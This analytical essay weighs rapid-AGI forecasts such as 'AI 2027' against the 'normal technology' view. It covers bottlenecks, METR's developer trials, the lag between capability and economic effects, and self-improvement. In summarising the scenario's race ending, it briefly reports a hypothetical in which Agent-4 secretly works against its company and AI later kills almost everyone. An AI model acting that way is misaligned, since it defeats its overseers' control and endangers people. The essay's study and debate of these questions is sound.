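# How fast could AI automate the economy? Objections to rapid AGI scenarios from slow adoption and bottlenecks

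## What the fast scenarios claim, and the objections to their speed

A rapid-automation scenario is a forecast written as a story about the near future. In it, AI takes over writing software, then AI research, and then, within a few years, much of the economy. The writers choose one path out of many, attach months and quantities to it, and ask readers to say where it goes wrong.

The main example is *AI 2027*, published online on 3 April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher whose similar forecast from 2021 held up well. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, had already called AI of roughly human ability by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less.

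### The chain of events in AI 2027

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. OpenBrain trains them primarily to be good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. A "progress multiplier" measures the effect. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it.

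The multiplier covers only better algorithms, meaning methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. The scenario estimates that these account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which still grows at its normal rate in the scenario. So when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall progress is only about 5 times as fast as before.

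These are the dates in *AI 2027* itself:

| Date in the story | What happens | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI agents help OpenBrain's researchers | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | 4 |
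| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: the same, for every cognitive task in AI research | 25, then 50 in September |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better at AI research than the best human | – |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every cognitive task | – |
| 2028 | AI-run industrial zones build robots and factories | – |

Much of the later argument concerns the step from coding to research. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Research goes only 4 times as fast, because coding was not the only bottleneck. Agent-3 is still weak at "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. But with coding automated, OpenBrain can mass-produce training exercises for that skill. This leads to Agent-4, which appears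 in the narrative in September, a month after the date in the scenario's own table. OpenBrain then runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to the labour of 15 million researchers. Research goes only 50 times as fast, because the company does not have enough chips to run all the experiments its AIs can think of. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

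The scenario reaches the physical economy in 2028, when the United States and China open special economic zones, waive regulations there, and let their AIs direct human workers in building new factories and converting old ones to make robots. The robots help build more factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. These events come from the "race" ending, in which OpenBrain continues despite signs that Agent-4 is working against it, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The scenario also has a "slowdown" ending in which humans keep control.

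AI 2027 is less certain about its timetable than its title suggests. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match top humans at virtually everything, but three of them had median forecasts of 2028, 2031 and 2031. They also thought the changes they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. An argument that 2027 is too early does not show that these changes will be slow once they start.

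### The vocabulary of the dispute

A capability is something an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, which counts as a capability even if no law firm ever used it for legal work.

Four further terms come from an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language model. Innovation is the development of products that use them. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on the essay, gives the AI code editor as an example. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use the product, as when a bank buys the editor for its programmers. Diffusion is the wider social process by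 which adoption grows, including changes to firms, rules and habits. It would include banks generally reorganising their software departments around such editors, and auditors working out what to require of machine-written code.

A bottleneck is a step that sets the pace of a whole process because the other steps must wait for it. If an AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute and the experiment then runs for a week, writing the code faster saves almost no time. Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly, which is different from whether it can do the task at all. A human travel agent, for example, is reliable enough that they may book you an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't send you to London by accident.

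The travel agent example comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote jointly with three of the scenario's authors. Their shared definition of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. Such a system could learn any desk job in a company while doing it, and match the best person there. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better, as when Agent-4 designs Agent-5.

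### Four objections, and where each one strikes

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will transform society over decades, as electricity did, mainly because organisations change slowly even when a useful tool is free and easy to get. People have to change their working habits, firms have to reorganise and legislators have to change the law, and better models do little to speed up any of this. The objection applies to the last step in the fast scenarios, from very capable AI to a transformed economy, and the two hold that it would stand even if progress in AI methods sped up without limit. It is much weaker against the earlier steps, which in AI 2027 all happen inside one company that is eager to use its own product. AI 2027 does allow for some delays outside that company. Pentagon procurement slows the military's use of AI in late 2026, and new medicines still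 move slowly through the American drug regulator in 2028. To limit delays to factories, the scenario puts them in zones where the usual rules do not apply.

Experiments and construction take time, however capable the planner. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, applies this to AI research itself. According to one insider, a laboratory tests a promising change at ten or twelve increasing sizes before trusting it in a full training run. These experiments can take days or weeks, and they all compete for the same chips. The reviewer therefore expects a superhuman coder to speed up research by a factor of between 1.2 and 3, compared with 4 in the scenario. This objection concerns the step from automated coding to automated research. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI can get some knowledge only from the world, such as whether a drug works, and that society limits how fast anyone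 may experiment on people. Building the robot factories at the end of the chain would also take time. The scenario's calculations already include bottlenecks, so the disagreement is over how much they slow progress. A smaller multiplier in March 2027 would delay every later date in the scenario.

Another objection is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, make too many errors. An agent can do well on average and still fail in ways that no competent employee would. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI forecasts, points out in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with "stumbling agents" and has a model that is great at AI research by the end of the same year. He thought six months was far too short, and expected false statements and silly blunders to plague agents for years. Such errors would undermine the first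 link, because coding isn't automated if a person has to check everything a coding agent does. They would also affect the last link, because firms hand over work only to systems they trust.

The AI 2027 side concedes much of this. In the joint statement in Asterisk, both sides said they would not be that surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. The AI 2027 side thinks such flaws will probably be fixed within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take much longer. This objection also goes out of date faster than the others, because the mistakes agents made in the spring of 2025 are poor evidence about agents now.

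Marcus also objects that a detailed scenario needs many things to come true, each of them on time, and calls this one "a house of improbable longshots". The objection is to the combination of steps, whatever one thinks of any single step. As an illustration, Marcus gives each of eight critical conditions a 5% chance and multiplies them as if they were independent, which comes to about four in a hundred billion. That figure is unreliable because the 5% is a guess and the steps are not independent, since a company that has automated coding is better placed to automate research. Marcus's conditions also include machines that turn on humanity, which a fast economic transformation does not need. The point about delay is stronger, because one late step delays everything that depends on it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, agrees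 that vague claims are more likely to come true but sees value in working through a specific path even when that path is unlikely.

### Slower is not the same as stalled

Most of these critics do not predict that AI capability is about to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and they agreed with *AI 2027* that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028. The Inference reviewer thought a superhuman coder could arrive any time from 2027 to 2035. Marcus comes closest to predicting a stall. He questioned whether the training methods of 2025 would carry over from mathematics and code to messier subjects, but would not promise that AGI was more than ten years off. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) argues that the strongest sceptical arguments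 dispute speed and scale, but not direction. Dan Williams is a philosopher who broadly sympathises with the sceptics, which gives his concession some weight.

The two camps disagree mainly about strong AGI. Both accept that AI short of it will spread fairly gradually, because industries hand over tasks only as they become convinced that the AI is reliable and build the infrastructure, interfaces and workflows to use it. They expect such AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically, because whenever it automates one part of the process, another part becomes the bottleneck. Both also accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if anyone built and deployed it within the next decade. AI 2027 argues that automating AI research will probably lead to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no laboratory can get there by itself, because a system would have to learn from long contact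 with the world, at a pace the laboratory doesn't control. So they disagree about the middle of the chain, from automated research to superintelligence, as well as about its end.

Most of these criticisms date from 2025, and the models have improved a lot since then. Williams, writing in November 2026, reports that the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. During 2026 AI systems found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in common software. They also solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, and a computer checked the proof. In November a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, judged that Anthropic's models had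 been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself. The scenario has a similar pace for January 2027, when a multiplier of 3 on half of progress makes progress about twice as fast overall, though the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. The scenario's forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025 and then began to pull them forward. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount.

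## Separating the date of a capability from the date of its effects

Kokotajlo's mid-2028 forecast and Lifland's later one are for an automated coder inside one company. The AI Futures Project counts a coder as automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That could happen while banks, hospitals and government offices work much as they did the year before. Other forecasts are tied to exam results or jobs, and people use "AGI" for all of these.

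### What would settle the forecast

The quickest way to tell what a predicted date refers to is to ask what evidence would show whether it was right. If marking a set of answers would be enough, the date is for a test score. If someone would have to visit a laboratory and see what its AI can do, the date is for a laboratory system. If a customer could check by trying to buy the system, the date is for a product. If checking would take statistics on jobs, hours or output, the date is for economic effects.

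Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, with parity defined by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor find this unsurprising given the definition, and think we can learn very little from it about AI's effects.

A laboratory date is harder to check. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Arrival here means roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. No company is likely to run that comparison, so outsiders will have to infer from other evidence whether that point has been reached.

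Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, uses a broader definition in *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in mid-2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. One commenter on the blog took this to mean that employment in such jobs should be collapsing by the end of 2027, and offered to bet against it. Others replied that what AI can do is a separate question from what it does do. In the same discussion, the technical lead of a software team described the job as "pretty much unrecognizable" from 18 months earlier, and an employee of a state agency replied that nothing there had changed.

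Separating the two dates doesn't resolve every disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to beat most existing benchmarks soon, but in the joint statement in Asterisk they also expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI. Both expectations can be right only if benchmark scores are a poor guide to useful work.

### Why a test score need not predict useful work

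GPT-4's bar exam result is their main example. The exam relies heavily on knowledge of the law, and language models are good at retrieving and applying what they have memorised. It gives much less weight to a lawyer's practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard format. A human who passes has probably picked up other abilities the exam doesn't test, but we can't assume the same of a model.

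Narayanan and Kapoor think that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the complex, contextual work that professionals do. For example, sorting legal requests by area of law makes a good benchmark because it has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing doesn't have them, because competent lawyers disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more than automating the sorting. Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem poor construct validity, which means that a test doesn't measure what people take it to measure.

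The scenario accepts that there is a gap but disputes its size. It treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating that research. This distinction is reasonable because a test made of research-engineering problems is closer to a researcher's job than the bar exam is to a lawyer's, though it still leaves out whatever its designers couldn't score.

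Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead used to forecast the arrival of an automated coder from METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concede that they don't know what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but it is much harder to measure than a test score.

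### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known attempt to measure uplift directly is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced developers, paid $150 an hour, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

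The developers' tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, including a lot that nobody had written down, so the AI couldn't use it.

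Becker and colleagues also found, in preliminary results, that agents working alone on some of these projects could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such work would pass an automatic test of the core function, but a developer would still have to finish it before it could be added to the project.

The sixteen developers in the study were working on code they knew very well, so they are not typical of programmers. The paper says that AI may help a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up these same developers. The 19% figure is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers. The finding that people misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points remains more relevant, because so much of the later evidence relies on what users report.

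METR (2026) published its follow-up in February. The study began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which write and run code with little supervision. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

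METR thinks these figures probably understate the real gain, because the developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them by hand, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. The estimate has moved from a slowdown towards a speed-up, and the developers' reluctance to work without AI also suggests that it had become more useful, but METR now considers the data unreliable and is changing the experiment's design.

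Asking people is easier, but they can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Part of the gap comes from people using AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

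METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used logs of seven staff members' work with Claude Code to estimate that they finished tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. Its author treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain. AI very probably speeds up programmers now, but a forecast based on "uplift" could start from 1.4, 3 or 13, depending on how uplift is measured.

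### Adding a lag to the date

A forecast of effects needs both an arrival date and a lag. Suppose a capability has a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, the same in 2030, the same in 2035, and a 25% chance of arriving later than that. Suppose too that wide effects follow after 2, 5 or 15 years, with a one-third chance of each, whatever the arrival date. The effects then come in these years:

| Capability arrives | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 15-year lag |
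|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2045 |
| 2035 | 2037 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Later | After 2037 | After 2040 | After 2050 |

Each of the twelve combinations has a one in twelve chance. The capability exists by 2032 in the top two rows, so the chance of that is 50%. The effects have arrived by then in only three of the twelve combinations, so the chance of that is 25%. Two people who share all of these beliefs could therefore appear to disagree if one says "even odds by 2032" about the capability and the other says "one in four by 2032" about the effects. The chance of wide effects reaches 50% only around 2040, ten years after the chance of the capability does.

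Alexander puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A separate estimate covers the "diffusion gap", the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. This gap includes releasing the system, getting past regulation, and adapting the AI to particular jobs. Alexander gives it a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten.

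The ten-year median starts from the personal computer, which Alexander estimates took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has so far spread faster on nearly every measure Alexander considers, though this depends heavily on how one counts use. Regulation is the main reason to expect a longer gap, but Alexander thinks it has delayed even Waymo, the driverless taxi company, by only about five years.

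Multiplying the two 25% figures gives about a 6% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and that AI does half of all knowledge work within three years of its arrival. The total chance of AI doing that much by 2030 is somewhat higher, because other timelines are possible, such as AGI in 2028 and a gap of two years, but it is still far below the 25% that prompted the offer of a bet. Several of the blog's readers also pointed out that AI doing half of today's tasks would not have to mean mass unemployment, because people might move to the tasks that remain.

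Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. One of the readers who did the sum reasonably doubted this. If AGI comes early because AI has sped up its own development, the same process might produce systems that are very good at getting themselves adopted. In the extreme case, where a gap of under three years follows every arrival by 2027, the combined chance is 25% instead of 6%. But an early arrival would also give firms and regulators less time to prepare, which could lengthen the gap.

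### The reply that one laboratory is enough

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's main answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that early AGI goes with a short gap between the capability and its effects. It argues that the project's critics focus on the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. In the project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, followed by the government and the military.

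An AI laboratory has few of the usual reasons to delay adopting AI. It is lightly regulated, its staff are unusually skilled at using AI, and little stops them from using a new model as soon as it exists. Recursive self-improvement could therefore produce superintelligence inside the laboratory before anyone else had adopted the new models. The laboratory can then use the superintelligence to reduce delays elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

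Alexander adds that a firm adopting computers has to find an IT department, security experts and specialist software, whereas AGI could do that work itself, starting the day after the firm signs the contract, and even plan the staff's training. Alexander's median estimate is four years from AGI to AI that is clearly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields, compared with ten years for the diffusion gap. So in most of the futures Alexander considers, superhuman AI arrives before AGI has finished spreading.

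The claim about adoption inside laboratories looks right. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR note with which some colleagues disagree, estimates how much this speeds up research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helps with nothing else, then in a standard economic model the researcher's total output grows by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power, which AI coders don't supply. A rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt accounts for this by raising 2.8 to the power of 0.55, which makes the laboratory's overall pace about 1.8 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if the code is long-winded or barely useful, and larger if AI also helps with tasks other than coding.

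METR's November estimate for Anthropic is similar. Lifland and colleagues take it to imply that AI has sped progress up to about 1.7 times its earlier rate, which would put reality five months ahead of their scenario. They reach this figure by crediting AI with 80% of a speed-up to 1.9 times the earlier rate. But the 80% is METR's guess, and the public version of its study leaves out key evidence, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 1.9 compares growth rates in a combined benchmark score, made up mostly of tasks with checkable results, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are. The objection about easily scored tasks therefore applies here too, because a laboratory whose models improve twice as fast on such tasks may not be getting twice as good at choosing what to research.

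The reply assumes that a laboratory can get from there to superintelligence with the chips it has and without long experience of the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it can do so without that experience, though they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

It also assumes that greater intelligence can shorten the delays that remain. That is plausible for installing software or training staff, but less obvious for building factories. The AI Futures Project admits the barriers there are higher, though it doesn't think they are insurmountable. The company or its government must also let the system work outside the laboratory, and officials must act on its advice, which they could refuse to do.

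If the reply is correct and every lag in the illustration above shrinks to two years, the chance of wide effects by 2032 rises from 25% to 50%, the same as the chance of the capability. Someone who gives the reply even odds of being correct should put the chance of wide effects at 37.5%. Alexander's lag estimates don't need this correction because they already allow for AI that speeds up its own adoption.

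## The "normal technology" account of AI and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for long lags as part of a general theory of how AI will affect society, which they set out in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Critics mainly object that the theory leaves out what happens if AI improves itself, a possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor have since taken more seriously.

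### What "normal" means

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to mean that it is a tool now, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people should treat it as one and keep control of it. They think keeping control requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have major effects. They argue against viewing AI as something like a separate species.

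Mixing prediction with prescription makes the essay harder to test. If companies hand important decisions to AI within a few years, the prediction fails, but its authors could reply that people ignored their advice. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without probabilities or an end date for the period they cover. The AI in that period is far more advanced than today's, and they decline to guess what follows, because nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted electricity. Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, reports that the project could not get them to give a timeline. In the reply, he guesses from the Industrial Revolution analogy that they might mean 50 to 100 years.

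### A speed limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something limits the speed of each stage between an AI method and its economic effects. For invention, the limit is that researchers crowd around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of over a billion citations in which new ideas were less likely to break through in larger fields. This is the weakest of their limits, because herding among humans is little evidence of how automated researchers would behave, but the rest of their argument doesn't depend on it.

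Their argument for a limit on innovation starts with what they call the ladder of generality. Each rung is a more general way of getting computers to do things, so a new task takes less work. Programmers once had to write out the logic of every task. With machine learning they only had to collect examples, and large language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. But the ladder may not lead to an AI that does everything out of the box and leaves no applications to develop.

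Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this where errors have serious consequences and the task is hard to simulate. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars crash freely while they learned. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so AI may have to go through such a loop separately in each industry, or even in each company.

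One of their examples has become less convincing. They pointed out that social media recommendation systems still needed about a million lines of code around the AI model, much of it written by hand. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog essay, replies that AI now writes more and more of that kind of code, including about 90% of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the argument from driving, because an AI can practise coding more easily than driving.

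Safety concerns and organisational habits limit adoption and diffusion. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which inflated its accuracy in testing but didn't help in practice. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. Elsewhere the delay comes from reorganising work, which took factories decades when they switched to electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor add that whatever AI automates becomes cheap, and people move to tasks it can't yet do. They therefore don't expect AI to take over a large part of the economy at any particular moment.

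### Power instead of intelligence

In the fast scenarios, intelligence is what changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to avoid the term and argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which humans owe to knowledge and tools. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, which makes them "superintelligent" by comparison.

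AI is another of these tools, so the essay compares AI working alone with people who use AI. It predicts that AI alone will far outperform them in relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one, because it rewards fast calculation, and a human partner can do little better than accept the machine's moves. Most work doesn't depend on that kind of speed. When speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the parts that need it and people keep control of the whole system.

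Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable system becomes dangerous only if it also has power, which people can withhold when they deploy it. They therefore expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. Specifying a task can take a lot of effort, as it does when outsourcing a software project. The essay also quotes the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who inspect the vehicle, secure the freight, make repairs and handle paperwork, all of which will be harder to automate than motorway driving.

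Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to oversee AI through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system access only to what it needs. Requiring a person to approve every action would waste most of the benefit, and the person would end up approving actions without checking them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to reward good oversight, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. Their evidence is that Waymo, the most cautious of four driverless-car companies, did best, while Cruise and Uber's unit dropped out. But they admit that the market did not reward caution in social media, because it is hard to trace the harm back to the product. Much office work may be closer to social media than to driving, since it can take years to discover that a contract was bad or a forecast was wrong.

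The division of labour also affects speed. As long as people have to specify and check the work, their attention is a bottleneck, and the economy can't run much faster than they can supervise it. If AI can specify and check the work too, that bottleneck disappears. The essay predicts that firms will be constantly tempted to remove it, and its argument depends on the resulting risks deterring them.

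### What evidence could count against the thesis

By the essay's own logic, the AI results of 2026 don't refute it, because its argument for slow effects holds even if progress in AI methods is "arbitrarily sped up". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already made a similar point that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many people had warmed to their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, and Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers might not have understood it. They wrote that a disappointing model is not evidence for the thesis, just as a breakthrough tomorrow would not be evidence against it.

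They also conceded that the thesis is "almost tautological" for anyone who shares their view of cause and effect. If it meant only that AI has to be used before it has effects, no evidence could count against it. But the restatement makes a stronger, falsifiable claim that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design.

That claim would be weakened if firms quickly gave AI consequential work with little human oversight and benefited from doing so. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay names the adoption rate of new applications as a key measure to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform a given field, because their claims about non-technical barriers face a much harder test from then on. Suppose that agents can do most of an occupation's work to a professional standard.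 The thesis is wrong about that occupation if most employers have reorganised around the agents three years later, and the fast scenarios are wrong about it if most of the work is still done as before after ten years.

Capability can count as evidence in another way, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the restatement that recursive self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Suppose a reader thinks the thesis has a 90% chance of being right without self-improvement and a 50% chance with it. If the reader gives self-improvement a 30% chance of happening, the thesis has a 78% chance of being right (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5). If a breakthrough raises the chance of self-improvement to 60%, the thesis's chance of being right falls to 66%. These numbers are invented, but any reader who accepts the footnote should lose some confidence in the thesis when a breakthrough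 makes self-improvement more likely, so the advice to ignore breakthroughs is too strong.

The two also think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly. They reason that their view and that of *AI 2027* rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, so a mixture risks contradicting itself. Someone who gives 60% to a transformation around 2050 and 40% to one around 2030 would therefore do better to prepare for both dates than for their average, 2042, which neither view predicts.

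Still, the two views can be combined consistently. Alexander's later estimates share one side's technical expectations but include a diffusion gap of about ten years, which is close to the slow diffusion the other side expects.

### Self-improvement and the limits outside the laboratory

Alexander replies that the main disagreement is over recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects it to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that make most claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Alexander finds it odd that Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a side issue.

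Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had said little about self-improvement because it would not lead to superintelligence. They argued that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI are external, so a better technical design can't remove them. They also thought the field was nowhere near self-improvement, and that more unsolved research problems stood in the way than they had first realised.

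Alexander has a good reply to part of this. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. Driverless cars probably needed two decades because AI learns much less from each hour of experience than a person does. How efficiently a system learns depends on its design, which self-improvement could change. One reader of the post objected that people may learn such skills quickly because evolution has equipped them with most of what they need, such as balance. In that case, AI might need far more than better learning methods to catch up. Even then, the delay would come from a limit in the AI, and nothing in the outside world would make it last two decades.

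The argument doesn't work for every bottleneck. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although its drawbacks are obvious. The delay comes from institutions that can't agree on or carry out a replacement, and an AI that learns faster could advise them but couldn't make them act. So some of the "external" limits are really limits on how current AI learns and could fall quickly, while others depend on people's consent and would remain.

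The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the shape of the change. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees that there will be no such moment, but argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

### Are people already near the limit?

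The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes its most testable predictions about forecasting and persuasion. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The reasoning is that much of the error in these tasks comes from chance, and that skilled people are already close to the lowest achievable error.

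Alexander sees no reason why the limit should fall at the human level, and says it is unclear what the human level even is. In 1980 an observer would have thought professional pundits were at the limit of forecasting skill. By 2010 it would have been "superforecasters", the small group with unusually good records whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified, and by 2020 teams of superforecasters. Each group beat the one before. Alexander concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, because forecasting may be nearer its limit than most skills. He also concedes that nobody knows where that limit is.

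Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had misread them as talking about biology. They argue that the lowest achievable error isn't fixed, because better polling and training reduce it, and that AI will improve human forecasters too. They claim that forecasting needs little computation compared with chess, so a trained team with modest tools can come close to the lowest achievable error.

This answers Alexander's history of forecasting, but it weakens the prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that if AI has to beat a human using AI, every improvement in AI also helps the human, and the prediction becomes true by construction. It cites Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who argued until at least 2017 that a human with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone. According to the essay, the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013.

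A fairer test, suggested by chess, would compare the AI alone with the same AI plus a trained human. If adding the human no longer improves the forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about forecasting, even if AI has made the human a much better forecaster.

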